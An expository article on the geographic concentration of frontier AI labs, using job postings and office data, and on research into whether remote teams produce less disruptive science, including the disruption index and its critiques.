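# Geographic Concentration of Frontier AI Research and the Evidence on Remote Collaboration

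## Where frontier AI research is done

Frontier AI research is the design, training and testing of the most capable current AI models. A few companies do most of it, and most of their researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. Other industries have also gathered in particular places, such as film in Los Angeles, and economists have tried to explain this clustering since the nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have used scientific papers and patents to study whether people who work in one place make discoveries that people working at a distance tend to miss. Their best-known finding is that teams in one place are somewhat more likely than scattered teams to produce disruptive work, meaning work that later authors cite instead of the studies it built on. Researchers dispute how large the difference is, what causes it and whether it has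 lasted.

If building a frontier AI model requires people to work near each other, countries that are behind will find it harder to catch up, and an international project with staff in several capitals will start at a disadvantage. Testing this requires knowing who works where, which is harder to establish than is often assumed.

### Frontier labs and the work inside them

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Nearly all of these labs are companies. There is no official list of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, looks for firms that train their own models as a core part of their business. It then favours those whose models are near the frontier or that matter most commercially, with no formal cut-off. In the United States, the labs usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

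Universities now produce almost no notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies working alone produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. Epoch AI's staff pick the notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations, so these counts don't cover every model released.

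A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while the strongest American models are available to the public only through their makers' own products and servers.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems. Researchers test changes on small models and use the best ones in a large training run, which can last more than 100 days at the leading labs. Others then fine-tune the resulting model. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds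 realistic simulated settings in which models practise long tasks, and that OpenAI was recruiting researchers to train models through self-play.

Software now does much of the labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Agents run in data centres that may be anywhere, so "where research is done" increasingly refers to the location of the people who choose the problems and judge the results.

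Those people have two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what they can write down in papers, code or manuals and share quickly. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as a feel for which odd-looking training runs will recover and which to stop. People mostly learn it by working with someone who has it. Codified knowledge can still be secret, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

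### What the job postings count

No frontier lab publishes a breakdown of its researchers by city, so the best evidence comes from job advertisements. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, Epoch AI, June 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and 63% listed Beijing. ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai have their headquarters in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and MiniMax in Shanghai. Hangzhou and Shanghai are about an hour apart by fast train, while Beijing is more than a thousand kilometres from both. Chinese frontier research is therefore centred on Beijing and the Hangzhou-Shanghai area, each of which is a cluster, a city or region where many organisations and workers in one field gather.

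Wu and colleagues report that postings at frontier labs were far more concentrated in the United States, with about 85% in San Francisco. They suggest two reasons for China's wider spread. Provinces compete to have a leading firm of their own and subsidise local companies, and strong universities in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang (the province around Hangzhou) supply graduates, whom Chinese labs hire with much less experience than American labs require. Both are plausible explanations, but the postings can't be used to test either.

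People are likely to repeat the 85% figure as the share of frontier research done in San Francisco. It is based on job postings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but Wu and colleagues do not state which of those companies' postings they counted. Three months earlier, Denain and Hutcheson had sorted the openings at the same four labs by type, and their numbers can be used to check the figure.

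In early March 2026, sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings, and 48% of those roles were outside the United States, so about 15% of its openings were sales jobs abroad. At OpenAI, sales made up 28% of openings and 45% of those were abroad, or about 13% of the total. San Francisco could therefore have held at most 85% of Anthropic's openings and 87% of OpenAI's, and only if every other opening at both companies was in the city.

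Frontier AI companies were also hiring outside San Francisco. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's list of openings, *Join our team*, included research roles in New York and Seattle, and an earlier version included policy roles in Washington. xAI was hiring people in London and Dubai to sell to governments. Google DeepMind does research at several sites, chiefly London. Unless hiring abroad collapsed between March and June, the 85% figure cannot be the share of all postings located only in San Francisco.

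The number could be correct under any of three readings. Wu and colleagues may have counted only technical jobs, as they did when comparing the experience employers ask for in the same article. They may have counted any posting that lists San Francisco among several cities, which is how the Chinese 93% was counted. Or they may have used "San Francisco" loosely to mean the whole Bay Area, including Google's campus in Mountain View, well south of the city. My best reading combines the first two, but outsiders can't be sure.

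A recount is possible because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. Until then, the safe claim is that San Francisco appears on most of the four labs' technical openings.

Even an accurate count of all job postings would be weak evidence of where researchers are hired, because research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings in March and 7% of OpenAI's. If 15% of a company's openings were outside San Francisco, all of its research openings could in principle be among them.

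Postings also measure hiring, not staff. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, twenty open roles may belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet, and a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. The few staff figures available come mostly from Anthropic. The company had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to its registration filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In July, according to a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*, Anthropic planned to double its New York staff to 1,000 within the year, which implies about 500 at the time. London had roughly 200 in June. Together, the two offices' staff equal about 13% of the September total and a larger share of the smaller workforce in early summer. San Francisco's share of Anthropic's staff was therefore probably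 below 85%, though still a large majority.

### Countries and American cities

AI jobs in the broad sense are much more spread out than jobs at frontier labs. The Brookings Institution's *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a study of 195 American metropolitan areas, found that the Bay Area had 13% of all AI-related job postings. Those postings would include jobs unrelated to frontier research, such as a machine-learning engineer at a bank in Charlotte. The study also scored each area on 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption. Only San Francisco and San Jose reached the top tier, "Superstars", but 28 other areas formed a strong second tier of "Star Hubs".

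Counts by country are even cruder. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. It credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution there. Britain's count is probably so low, even though much of Google DeepMind works in London, because Google counts as an American institution wherever its employees work.

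A large pool of talent does not guarantee a frontier lab either. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain, in data that leave out China. Europe's two notable models in 2025 came from Britain and France, and none came from Germany.

### Offices, headquarters and data centres

Companies have opened AI offices abroad for years, but the number of offices is a poor guide to where their AI staff work. In about 2020, CSET found 62 corporate labs doing AI research and development for Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and 68% of those labs were outside the United States. But 68% of the AI workers at those four companies plus Amazon and Apple were in the United States, with nearly half of the worldwide total in the Bay Area and the Seattle region. Most of the foreign labs were small. About 85% of the labs in North America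 and Europe did some basic research, while most of those in countries such as India and Israel concentrated on applied research or development. Companies went abroad mainly for access to talent, and American immigration limits added to the pressure to do so.

The 2026 wave of openings is larger, with the biggest share in London. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of the year, against 211,000 in all of 2025. Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times its headcount there, OpenAI opened its first permanent British office, and Google was moving teams into a new building in King's Cross. Frontier research is clearly done in London. Inference Jobs' recruitment board, *Frontier AI Jobs*, listed an on-site Google DeepMind opening there for a research engineer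 in frontier safety, and Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers also lists London. It is unclear from the lease how many of Anthropic's 800 desks will go to researchers.

*OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for 450 Irish hires and an "applied AI lab" in Dublin. Despite its name, the lab does no research. Its engineers work with customers who are building on OpenAI's existing models. OpenAI put the first such lab in Singapore, with about 200 staff planned. OpenAI also has a legal reason to have privacy engineers in Dublin, whatever the local supply of AI talent. The Irish data regulator recognises OpenAI's Irish company as the group's single establishment in the European Union, a status that requires the Irish office to take real decisions about personal data.

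Anthropic has expanded in several cities. Its New York office was already its largest outside San Francisco, and the company recruits researchers there. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports a government agreement on safety and model evaluation but gives no headcount for the office. *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (Petersen, 2026) reports growth in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the German-language *Presse* (2026) reports a lease in Zurich for about 150 workplaces. Cambridge has MIT and Zurich has ETH, so both would suit a research site, but openings for researchers would be better evidence of one than a new office.

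Chinese firms are also hiring abroad. MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco in June, and others in cities from London to Mexico City. It earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, so presumably many of those jobs are meant to serve local customers.

A company's headquarters address is weaker evidence of where it does research than the location of its offices. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as the company's place of incorporation and a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco as its principal executive office.

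Data centres are built where power, land and permits are available. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States and 529 in Germany, which ranks second, but this count ignores their size. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, measure computing power instead and estimate that 72% of the AI computing added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China. Even within a country, data centres can be far from researchers. DeepSeek has advertised for data-centre operations staff in Inner Mongolia, more than a thousand kilometres from its headquarters in Hangzhou. This distance hinders researchers little because they can use the chips over a network, but distance from colleagues is a harder problem.

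### Same building, same city, same country

The members of an onsite team all work in one place, while a remote team has members in two or more places. Ten engineers in a San Francisco office and two in a London office make a remote team, even if all twelve commute every day. Labour-market reports instead use "remote" for jobs that people can do from home. Rachitsky (2026) uses the word this way in *State of the tech job market* when he writes that remote work in technology is at a record low while jobs gather in the Bay Area.

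"One place" can mean several things, and a study's result may depend on which it uses. Three scales matter most for AI labs.

People in the same building meet without arranging to, overhear a problem at the next desk, or look at a puzzling result on a colleague's screen. Many frontier research jobs require working in the office, including the DeepMind role in London and a similar one at Anthropic in San Francisco, both of which the recruitment board marks as on-site.

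People in the same city can meet easily with a little planning. Although OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals in separate buildings, their employees in San Francisco can have dinner together, and an engineer can switch companies without moving house. Clusters operate at the scale of a city, so a company can be part of one even if it never cooperates with its neighbours.

Offices in the same country share laws and usually a language, and staff can work at any of them without a new visa. They often share most of the working day as well. Anthropic's San Francisco and New York offices are three hours apart, while San Francisco and London are eight hours apart, so staff in San Francisco arrive as those in London go home. China has a single time zone, and DeepSeek's staff in Hangzhou and Inner Mongolia start work at the same hour.

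A team can count as remote or onsite depending on whether a study sorts researchers by city or by listed institution. If two Anthropic researchers in San Francisco write a paper with one in New York, the team is remote by city but onsite by institution.

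## Whether distant teams produce fewer breakthroughs

The two largest studies of distance and discovery differ on this choice between city and institution, and their results partly differ too. Both rely on publication records, which list each paper's authors and their institutions, so a researcher can work out how far apart the authors were. Citations give some idea of a paper's effect on its field, but a plain count is a poor guide because a paper that confirms an accepted theory can collect as many as a paper that replaces one. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a different score for patents in 2017, now called the disruption index, or D, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019.

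### The disruption index

To score a paper, researchers look at every later paper that cites it or cites anything in its reference list. They count *a*, the later papers that cite the paper and none of its references; *b*, those that cite the paper together with at least one of its references; and *c*, those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

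and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose 40 later papers cite only the paper itself, 10 cite it with its references and 50 cite only the references. Then D = (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30. Later authors mostly cited the paper and left out the work behind it, so it counts as disruptive. If the counts are 10, 40 and 50, D is −0.30 and the paper counts as developing, because later authors mostly cited it as one more step in an existing line of work.

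Because the count *c* appears only in the denominator, a larger *c* moves a score towards zero without changing its sign. With a = 40, b = 10 and c = 2,950, D is 0.01. Most scores are tiny because many papers build on heavily cited work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 human genome paper scores −0.017, which is still low enough to put it among the 6% most developing papers.

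Studies often test only whether D is above zero, which is true whenever *a* exceeds *b*. A single citation can decide this, and about a quarter of papers pass, so calling all of them breakthroughs is an overstatement.

### Onsite and remote teams compared

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023) is the usual source for the claim that remote teams disrupt less. Lin, Frey and Wu scored 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020 for disruption. The papers are all journal articles with at least two authors, so the study leaves out conference papers, which computer scientists rely on heavily.

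Lin and colleagues placed each author in the city of their institution and counted a team as onsite if everyone was in the same city. A paper by one author at Carnegie Mellon and one at the University of Pittsburgh is therefore onsite, since both universities are in Pittsburgh. For patents, they had inventors' home addresses, so two engineers who share an office but live in different towns count as a remote team. This probably helps explain why 75% of the patents came from remote teams, compared with 32% of the papers, and why 70% of the remote patent teams were less than 200 km apart.

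As the average distance between team members rises from 0 km to more than 600 km, the chance that D is above zero falls from 28% to 22% for papers and from 67% to 55% for patents. Most of the drop for papers, from 28% to 24%, appears even in remote teams that share a time zone, so mismatched working hours cannot fully explain it.

These are raw differences, and remote teams differ from onsite teams in more than distance. They are larger, and they are more common in recent decades, when average D was lower. Lin and colleagues therefore added statistical controls to compare teams of similar size, field and period. They also added author fixed effects, which compare a scientist's remote papers with the same scientist's onsite papers. With all these controls, the chance of D above zero falls from 20.4% at 0 km to 19.5% beyond 600 km for papers, and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents.

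Lin and colleagues also report how far remote teams of any distance fall short of onsite teams as each control goes in:

| Controls included so far | Papers: shortfall in percentage points | Patents: shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Team size | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Before or after 2000 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Field | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Author fixed effects | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Career age, mix of disciplines, strength of ties | 0.9 | 0.8 |

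Selection, meaning that people or projects differ before distance has any effect, shows up more clearly in the patent column. A gap of 5.8 points shrinks to 0.5 once the regression compares inventors with themselves, so most of the raw difference in patents is between inventors. For papers, team size and date account for nearly half of the raw gap, and author identity for about a quarter. Lin and colleagues suggest that less disruptive scholars tend to end up at more marginal universities, where they gain more from distant partners. This breakdown is rough because it depends on the order in which the controls are added, and because from the fifth row on the regressions count each paper once per author, which gives big teams more weight.

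Author fixed effects don't control for which projects scientists choose to do remotely. A biologist might develop her boldest idea with the colleague down the hall and also supply samples to a consortium on another continent. Her remote papers would then score lower even if distance did no harm. The bias could also run the other way. If scientists accept distance mainly for ambitious projects that need a rare specialist, the true harm from distance would be larger than 0.9 points.

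The control for date is also crude. It records only whether a paper appeared before or after 2000, so it puts an onsite paper from 1965 and a remote paper from 1998 in the same category. D fell and remote teams spread within both periods, which may account for some of the last 0.9 points.

By contrast, average citations in the first five years rise with the distance between collaborators, for both papers and patents. A university that judged its staff by citations would therefore see no reason to discourage remote teams.

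### Who conceives the research

Lin and colleagues explain the shortfall by arguing that early ideas are largely tacit and so hard to share at a distance, while later technical work is easier to divide. To test this, they collected author contribution statements from 89,575 papers published between 2003 and 2020 in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, with about two thirds coming from *PLOS ONE*.

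In the study, 21,373 scientists had published with both onsite and remote teams. They helped conceive the research in 63% of their onsite projects and 51% of their remote ones. The figures were 60% and 49% for writing, and 58% and 50% for data analysis, but hardly differed for performing experiments, at 42% and 43%.

Team size explains part of the 12-point drop in conceiving research among distant teams. About 90% of members help conceive the work in a team of two, compared with about 40% in a team of ten, so members of larger teams usually have less say in the idea wherever they work. Controlling for team size, field and period reduces the drop to 5.4 points. Lin and colleagues also studied 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely. The pairs conceived research jointly in 33.5% of onsite cases and 28.3% of remote ones, and the controls reduced that difference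 to about two points.

Differences in seniority matter more in remote teams. In onsite teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together was about 34%, whether their citation records were similar or very different. In remote teams, it was 33% for authors with equal records but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that onsite teams give newcomers a way into conceptual work, but acknowledge that the onsite figure may partly reflect students working with their own supervisors, who are bound to discuss ideas with them.

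The statements can't show whether the distance or the division of labour came first. A team that already has its idea may look for someone who can run a particular assay, and that person is often in another city. Still, the result doesn't depend on D, and it fits what Lin and colleagues expected. Experiments on face-to-face work can separate cause from selection more clearly.

### Teams that split up

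Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, used the same database of papers, Microsoft Academic Graph, but followed teams over time. (Frey worked on both studies.) They defined a team as a fixed set of authors, so a group that gained or lost a member became a new team. A team was onsite if all its authors gave the same institution. A team counted as disruptive in a given year if the average D of its papers was in the top 10% of the whole 1961–2020 sample, a stricter test than D above zero.

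Across 12.9 million teams, remote teams were 2.0 percentage points less likely to meet that threshold than onsite teams in the same field and year. Among onsite teams, 10.8% met it.

That comparison is still between different teams. About 13% of teams published together in more than one year, and some of these switched between onsite and remote, usually going remote when a member changed institution. Chen and colleagues compared each such team with itself, controlling for conditions in its field that year. On average, a team was 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work when remote, on a base of about 10%. Their introduction puts the effect of going remote at around 2 points, which matches the raw gap between teams and the shortfall in the fourth year after the switch, but is larger than the average within a team.

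The estimated effect of distance was negative and statistically significant before 1990, in the 1990s and in the 2000s. It was slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero in the 2010s, and positive and significant after 2015. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better tools, pointing out that Google Drive and Zoom arrived in 2012, Slack in 2013 and Microsoft Teams in 2017.

They test this explanation using broadband data. They estimate a penalty of 1.0 point where nobody has a broadband subscription, shrinking by 1.6 points for each subscription per person. The best-connected teams in their data had 0.62 subscriptions per person, which brings the estimated penalty almost exactly to zero. Better connections could therefore explain why the penalty disappeared, but not why remote teams would have an advantage after 2015. The broadband estimate is also only weakly significant.

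Another of their results, which may explain more, is that after 2010 remote teams did about 2.8 points better if the average ranking of their members' universities had risen. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that a member who moves to a stronger university can now pass its benefits back to the old team. The improvement could also arise because strong universities hire people whose work is already going well.

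### Why the two studies differ

Lin and colleagues report that distant teams have a small, lasting disadvantage in producing breakthroughs, while Chen and colleagues report that the disadvantage disappeared. Both groups used the same database, so the difference must come from their definitions and methods.

The two studies define distance differently. If a postdoc moves from Harvard to MIT, Chen and colleagues count her old team as remote, although both universities are in Cambridge. Lin and colleagues count it as onsite. In every decade, short moves like this should dilute the penalty that Chen and colleagues measure, perhaps to near zero, but they can't turn it into an advantage.

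Chen and colleagues used a single top-10% cutoff for all sixty years, and since scores fell over time, fewer recent teams clear it. A penalty measured in percentage points will shrink when fewer teams of either kind succeed, so this too explains a fading penalty but not a reversal.

Following fixed teams may matter more. Members of a team that splits up have already worked in one place and know each other's habits. They may also be finishing ideas they began in person, and an author who moves before publication may list the new institution on work done at the old one. Many of the remote teams in Lin and colleagues' data probably never shared a building. Both results could be right, since video calls may work well enough for old colleagues but poorly for strangers developing an idea.

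The last candidate is the citation window, the time that papers have had to collect citations. A paper from 2018 had only two or three years before the data ended. Chen and colleagues compare teams within the same field and year, which removes any effect that all recent papers share, but not the bias that would arise if remote papers collected citations faster than onsite ones.

Research on team size suggests that the length of the citation window can affect which teams look more disruptive. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu found that larger teams can look more disruptive over a short window, but that their disadvantage re-emerges as the window lengthens. However, in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), Huang and Xie calculated the ordinary disruption index for papers published before 1990 and found lower scores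 for larger teams at every window from two to thirty years. The window's effect may therefore vary with the period, and neither study measures how it affects comparisons between distant and co-located teams.

Lin and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with a fading penalty. They estimate a penalty for papers of 1.3 points before 2000 and 0.8 points afterwards, and the later period combines a decade in which Chen and colleagues found a penalty with one in which they found none. The penalty for patents shows no sign of fading. A fair test would score every paper on its first ten years of citations and repeat the comparison for each decade. Papers from 2015 now have ten years of citations, so researchers could already run this test on the early 2010s.

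### Citations after 2020

The pandemic resembled an experiment in remote work because it forced almost everyone to work remotely at once. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million arXiv preprints posted between 2000 and 2023. The average distance between co-authors' institutions grew throughout the period and rose sharply after 2021. Excluding work on COVID-19, citations in a preprint's first year rose until 2020 and then fell. Venturini and colleagues suggest that losing unplanned meetings lowered research quality.

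The data don't support that conclusion because they form a single series over time, and much else changed in 2020. Laboratories shut, conferences moved online or were cancelled, and parents had children at home. The sample also grew from about 96,000 preprints a year in 2015–2019 to about 147,000 a year in 2021–2023, so the typical author or topic may have changed.

The timing also fits poorly with the claim that distance lowers citations. First-year citations began falling in 2020, but the share of collaborations between different institutions fell from 2015 to 2021 and rose only afterward. Before 2020, distance and citations had risen together for twenty years, so inferring cause from these trends would also imply that distance raised citations in the earlier period.

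Another problem is that Venturini and colleagues calculated distances from institutional affiliations. Two people in the same department who spent 2020 working from home have a distance of zero, though they had lost the in-person contact that the explanation is about. A stronger design would compare authors whose collaborations became more distant after 2020 with similar authors whose collaborations didn't.

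### The dispute over the index

Most criticism of D concerns a different question, whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that average D had fallen for decades in both papers and patents. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the fall to database entries with no recorded references. If a paper has no recorded references, *b* and *c* are both zero, so D equals 1 once another paper cites it.

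The 2023 study's data contained 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, which a bug in the plotting software had left out of the published chart. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared, and for patents it became much smaller. Such entries were more common in the older records, and most were errors. Of 100 papers listed without references, 93 had references in the original document.

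Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that when they excluded papers without references from the dataset Holst and colleagues had used, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that the dataset contained many editorials, obituaries and other items that wouldn't be expected to have references, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Missing references evidently can't explain all of the decline.

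Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) raise a second objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They argue that reference lists have grown longer over time, which lowers D whether or not research has changed. The more works a paper cites, the more likely a later paper citing it is to also cite one of them, which moves the later paper from *a* to *b*. They found that disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015.

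Park and colleagues partly answer this by randomly shuffling the network's citations while keeping each paper's number of references and citations. On a version of the index without *c*, the decline appears in the real network but not in the shuffled ones.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, catalogued 105 studies of the trend in disruptiveness, and the large majority found a decline. Three of the inventory's five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, and Funk helped to invent the disruption index. The inventory counts the critique by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline because their regressions still showed a significant downward trend, even though the critique disputes the decline. The count of 105 also overstates the amount of independent evidence, since at least twenty of the studies used Microsoft Academic Graph and would share its faults.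 The more useful studies don't rely on citations. They measure change from the text of patents, or from how often new firms displace leading ones, and most of these also point to a decline.

The debate turned to team size in October 2026, when Huang and Xie reported that, across 47 million papers, D drops steeply as reference lists lengthen, turning negative on average at about 11 references and levelling off at about 30. Larger teams cite more references, so they score lower. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths, larger teams scored higher than smaller ones. They also proposed an alternative score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It identifies Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs far better than D does.

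Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, rejected the new score within weeks. Lin and Wu also co-wrote the remote-team study. Their main example is a 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, from sodium atoms after another group had first made one from rubidium atoms. The paper's D score is −0.55, as one would expect for work that built directly on an earlier discovery, but its new score is +0.61.

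When a paper is compared with a single reference, the result can be negative only if that reference has more than half as many citations as the paper. Most reference lists include many little-cited works, and each one pushes a famous paper's average up towards 1. The new score was positive for 106 of the 107 Nobel papers with a negative D.

That is a serious flaw in the alternative, but it doesn't answer the original criticism of D. Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equal numbers of references (20, 30 and 40) and found that papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% most developing. They didn't show that multi-author papers were less likely to be disruptive, which is a separate claim. The deletion exercise may have overcorrected, because removing references raises D mechanically and Huang and Xie removed them only from papers with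 more than one author.

### Whether the objections reach the comparison of onsite and remote teams

An error that affects all papers from one year equally distorts a trend over time, but it cancels out in a comparison of onsite and remote teams within that year. It biases comparisons between the two only if it affects one kind of team more than the other, or if the study controls poorly for date.

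Missing references could make onsite teams look more disruptive than they were, because both missing references and onsite teams are more common in older records. This problem doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' results. The scores in their sample have a standard deviation of 0.047, which would have been at least twice as large if even 1% of the scores had been exactly 1. Lin and colleagues' results are more vulnerable, since they list several filters for their papers but none for missing references. They did require every author's affiliation to be on record, which probably removed many of the worst entries.

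The length of reference lists is a bigger concern. By the end of the period Lin and colleagues studied, remote teams averaged 5.2 authors and onsite teams 4.3, and larger teams cite more works. Lin and colleagues controlled for team size but not for the number of references. If remote teams cite more works than onsite teams of the same size, perhaps because each member adds a local literature, part of the remaining gap is an artefact of the index. A small difference in reference counts could produce a gap of 0.9 points.

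The best available check comes from *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025), whose main question is whether papers are more disruptive when the works they cite don't cite one another. Its regression covers 9.9 million Web of Science papers and controls for factors including the number of references, team size, year and discipline. With these controls, greater distance between team members is still associated with lower disruption scores (D).

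The coefficients are on a common scale and can be compared directly. The coefficient for distance (−0.023) is similar in magnitude to that for the number of references (−0.021) and much larger than that for team size (−0.003). All three are small compared with the coefficient for citing works that don't cite one another (0.277). Remote teams cite such works less than onsite teams do, and Yu and colleagues find that this difference accounts for part of the link between distance and D. People in one place may be better at combining separate lines of work, or they may just choose different topics.

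This makes it unlikely that longer reference lists explain the whole gap, but doesn't rule it out, because the regression assumes a straight-line relationship while Huang and Xie's curve is steep at first and then flat. Huang and Xie didn't look at distance. Applying their method to onsite and remote teams, or comparing only papers with equally long reference lists, would test this directly.

Lin and colleagues have one result on new ideas that doesn't rely on citations, so disputes about reference lists can't affect it. They found that 0.40% of onsite papers introduced a new scientific concept, against 0.32% of remote ones. For patents, 3.33% of onsite ones introduced a new technology code, against 3.22% of remote ones. But these are raw shares. The 4.8-point gap in D was also a raw difference, and it shrank by four fifths once Lin and colleagues added their controls. The difference in new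 concepts could shrink just as much.

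## What working side by side changes

Records of papers and patents show which institutions people worked from, but not what people lose when they stop sharing an office. To study that directly, some researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person or at a distance. Others used events that moved people regardless of their work, such as the office closures of 2020 or the removal of asbestos from a Paris campus. These designs reduce selection bias, but they measure small outcomes, such as the ideas from one meeting or the comments on a piece of code, because breakthroughs are too rare to count in an experiment.

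### Coming up with ideas

Lin and colleagues argued that distance does the most harm early in a project, while people are still working out what to do. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested a version of this in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022). They recruited 1,490 people from a telecommunications infrastructure company in five countries and paired them at random. Some pairs met in person and others by video. Each pair thought up new product ideas and then chose one to submit to the company.

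According to Nature Asia, the pairs who met in person had more ideas and more creative ones, but the video pairs were just as good at choosing which idea to pursue. Scientific American reports that the two groups' submitted ideas were of similar quality. A company may therefore lose little by meeting on video if it needs only one decent proposal, but it would lose more if it keeps the whole list of ideas to return to later.

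Two explanations of why video calls hinder idea generation lead to different advice. Horvát and Uzzi (2022), in their commentary *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, attribute to Brucks and Levav the view that a screen limits how much information teammates can share. Brucks herself has stressed attention. She told reporters that people are most creative when they are unfocused, and she recommends turning the camera off while thinking up ideas so that everyone can walk around. A phone call should be worse than video if the problem is lost information, but better if the problem is a fixed gaze.

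Brucks doesn't expect the effect to fade as people get used to video. She told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that engineers doing high-tech brainstorming showed the same loss as volunteers doing simple tasks in a laboratory. That is a fair argument about familiarity with the software, but the pairs came together for only one session, so it doesn't cover familiarity with the other person. Chen and colleagues' results on teams that split up suggest that old colleagues may cope better.

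Brucks and Levav also left out a group of engineers in Poland who had met in a hotel conference room. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the engineers largely ignored the instructions and took more interest in the coffee and cookies. Dropping people who didn't do the task is reasonable, but researchers make that choice after seeing how a session went.

Researchers have more recently tried to close the gap with better technology. *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, a January 2026 experiment, compared meetings in person, in virtual reality and on video. Although physiological synchrony may have been similar in virtual reality and in person, participants felt most strongly that they were together when they met in person and least strongly on video. Virtual reality came in between, and its advantage over video was not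 statistically significant.

*The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* (2026) argues that working away from the office should help people think through unfamiliar problems, because they can choose their hours and avoid interruptions. This is compatible with Brucks and Levav's result, since they compared two ways of talking to a partner and didn't measure what either person would have thought of alone.

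### Ties between groups

People also get ideas from outside their own team, often from someone they barely know. Sociologists call these connections weak ties, and since Mark Granovetter's work in 1973 have regarded them as important for spreading news and opportunities, because close colleagues mostly know the same things.

When Microsoft sent its staff home in 2020, some already worked remotely. Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, used this to separate the effects of company-wide remote work from the other effects of the pandemic. They analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 American employees over the first six months of that year. Remote work made the company's collaboration network more static and siloed, with fewer links between its parts. Employees also shifted from live communication towards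 email and messages. Yang and colleagues conclude that these changes may make it harder for employees to get new information, although they did not measure the quality of the work.

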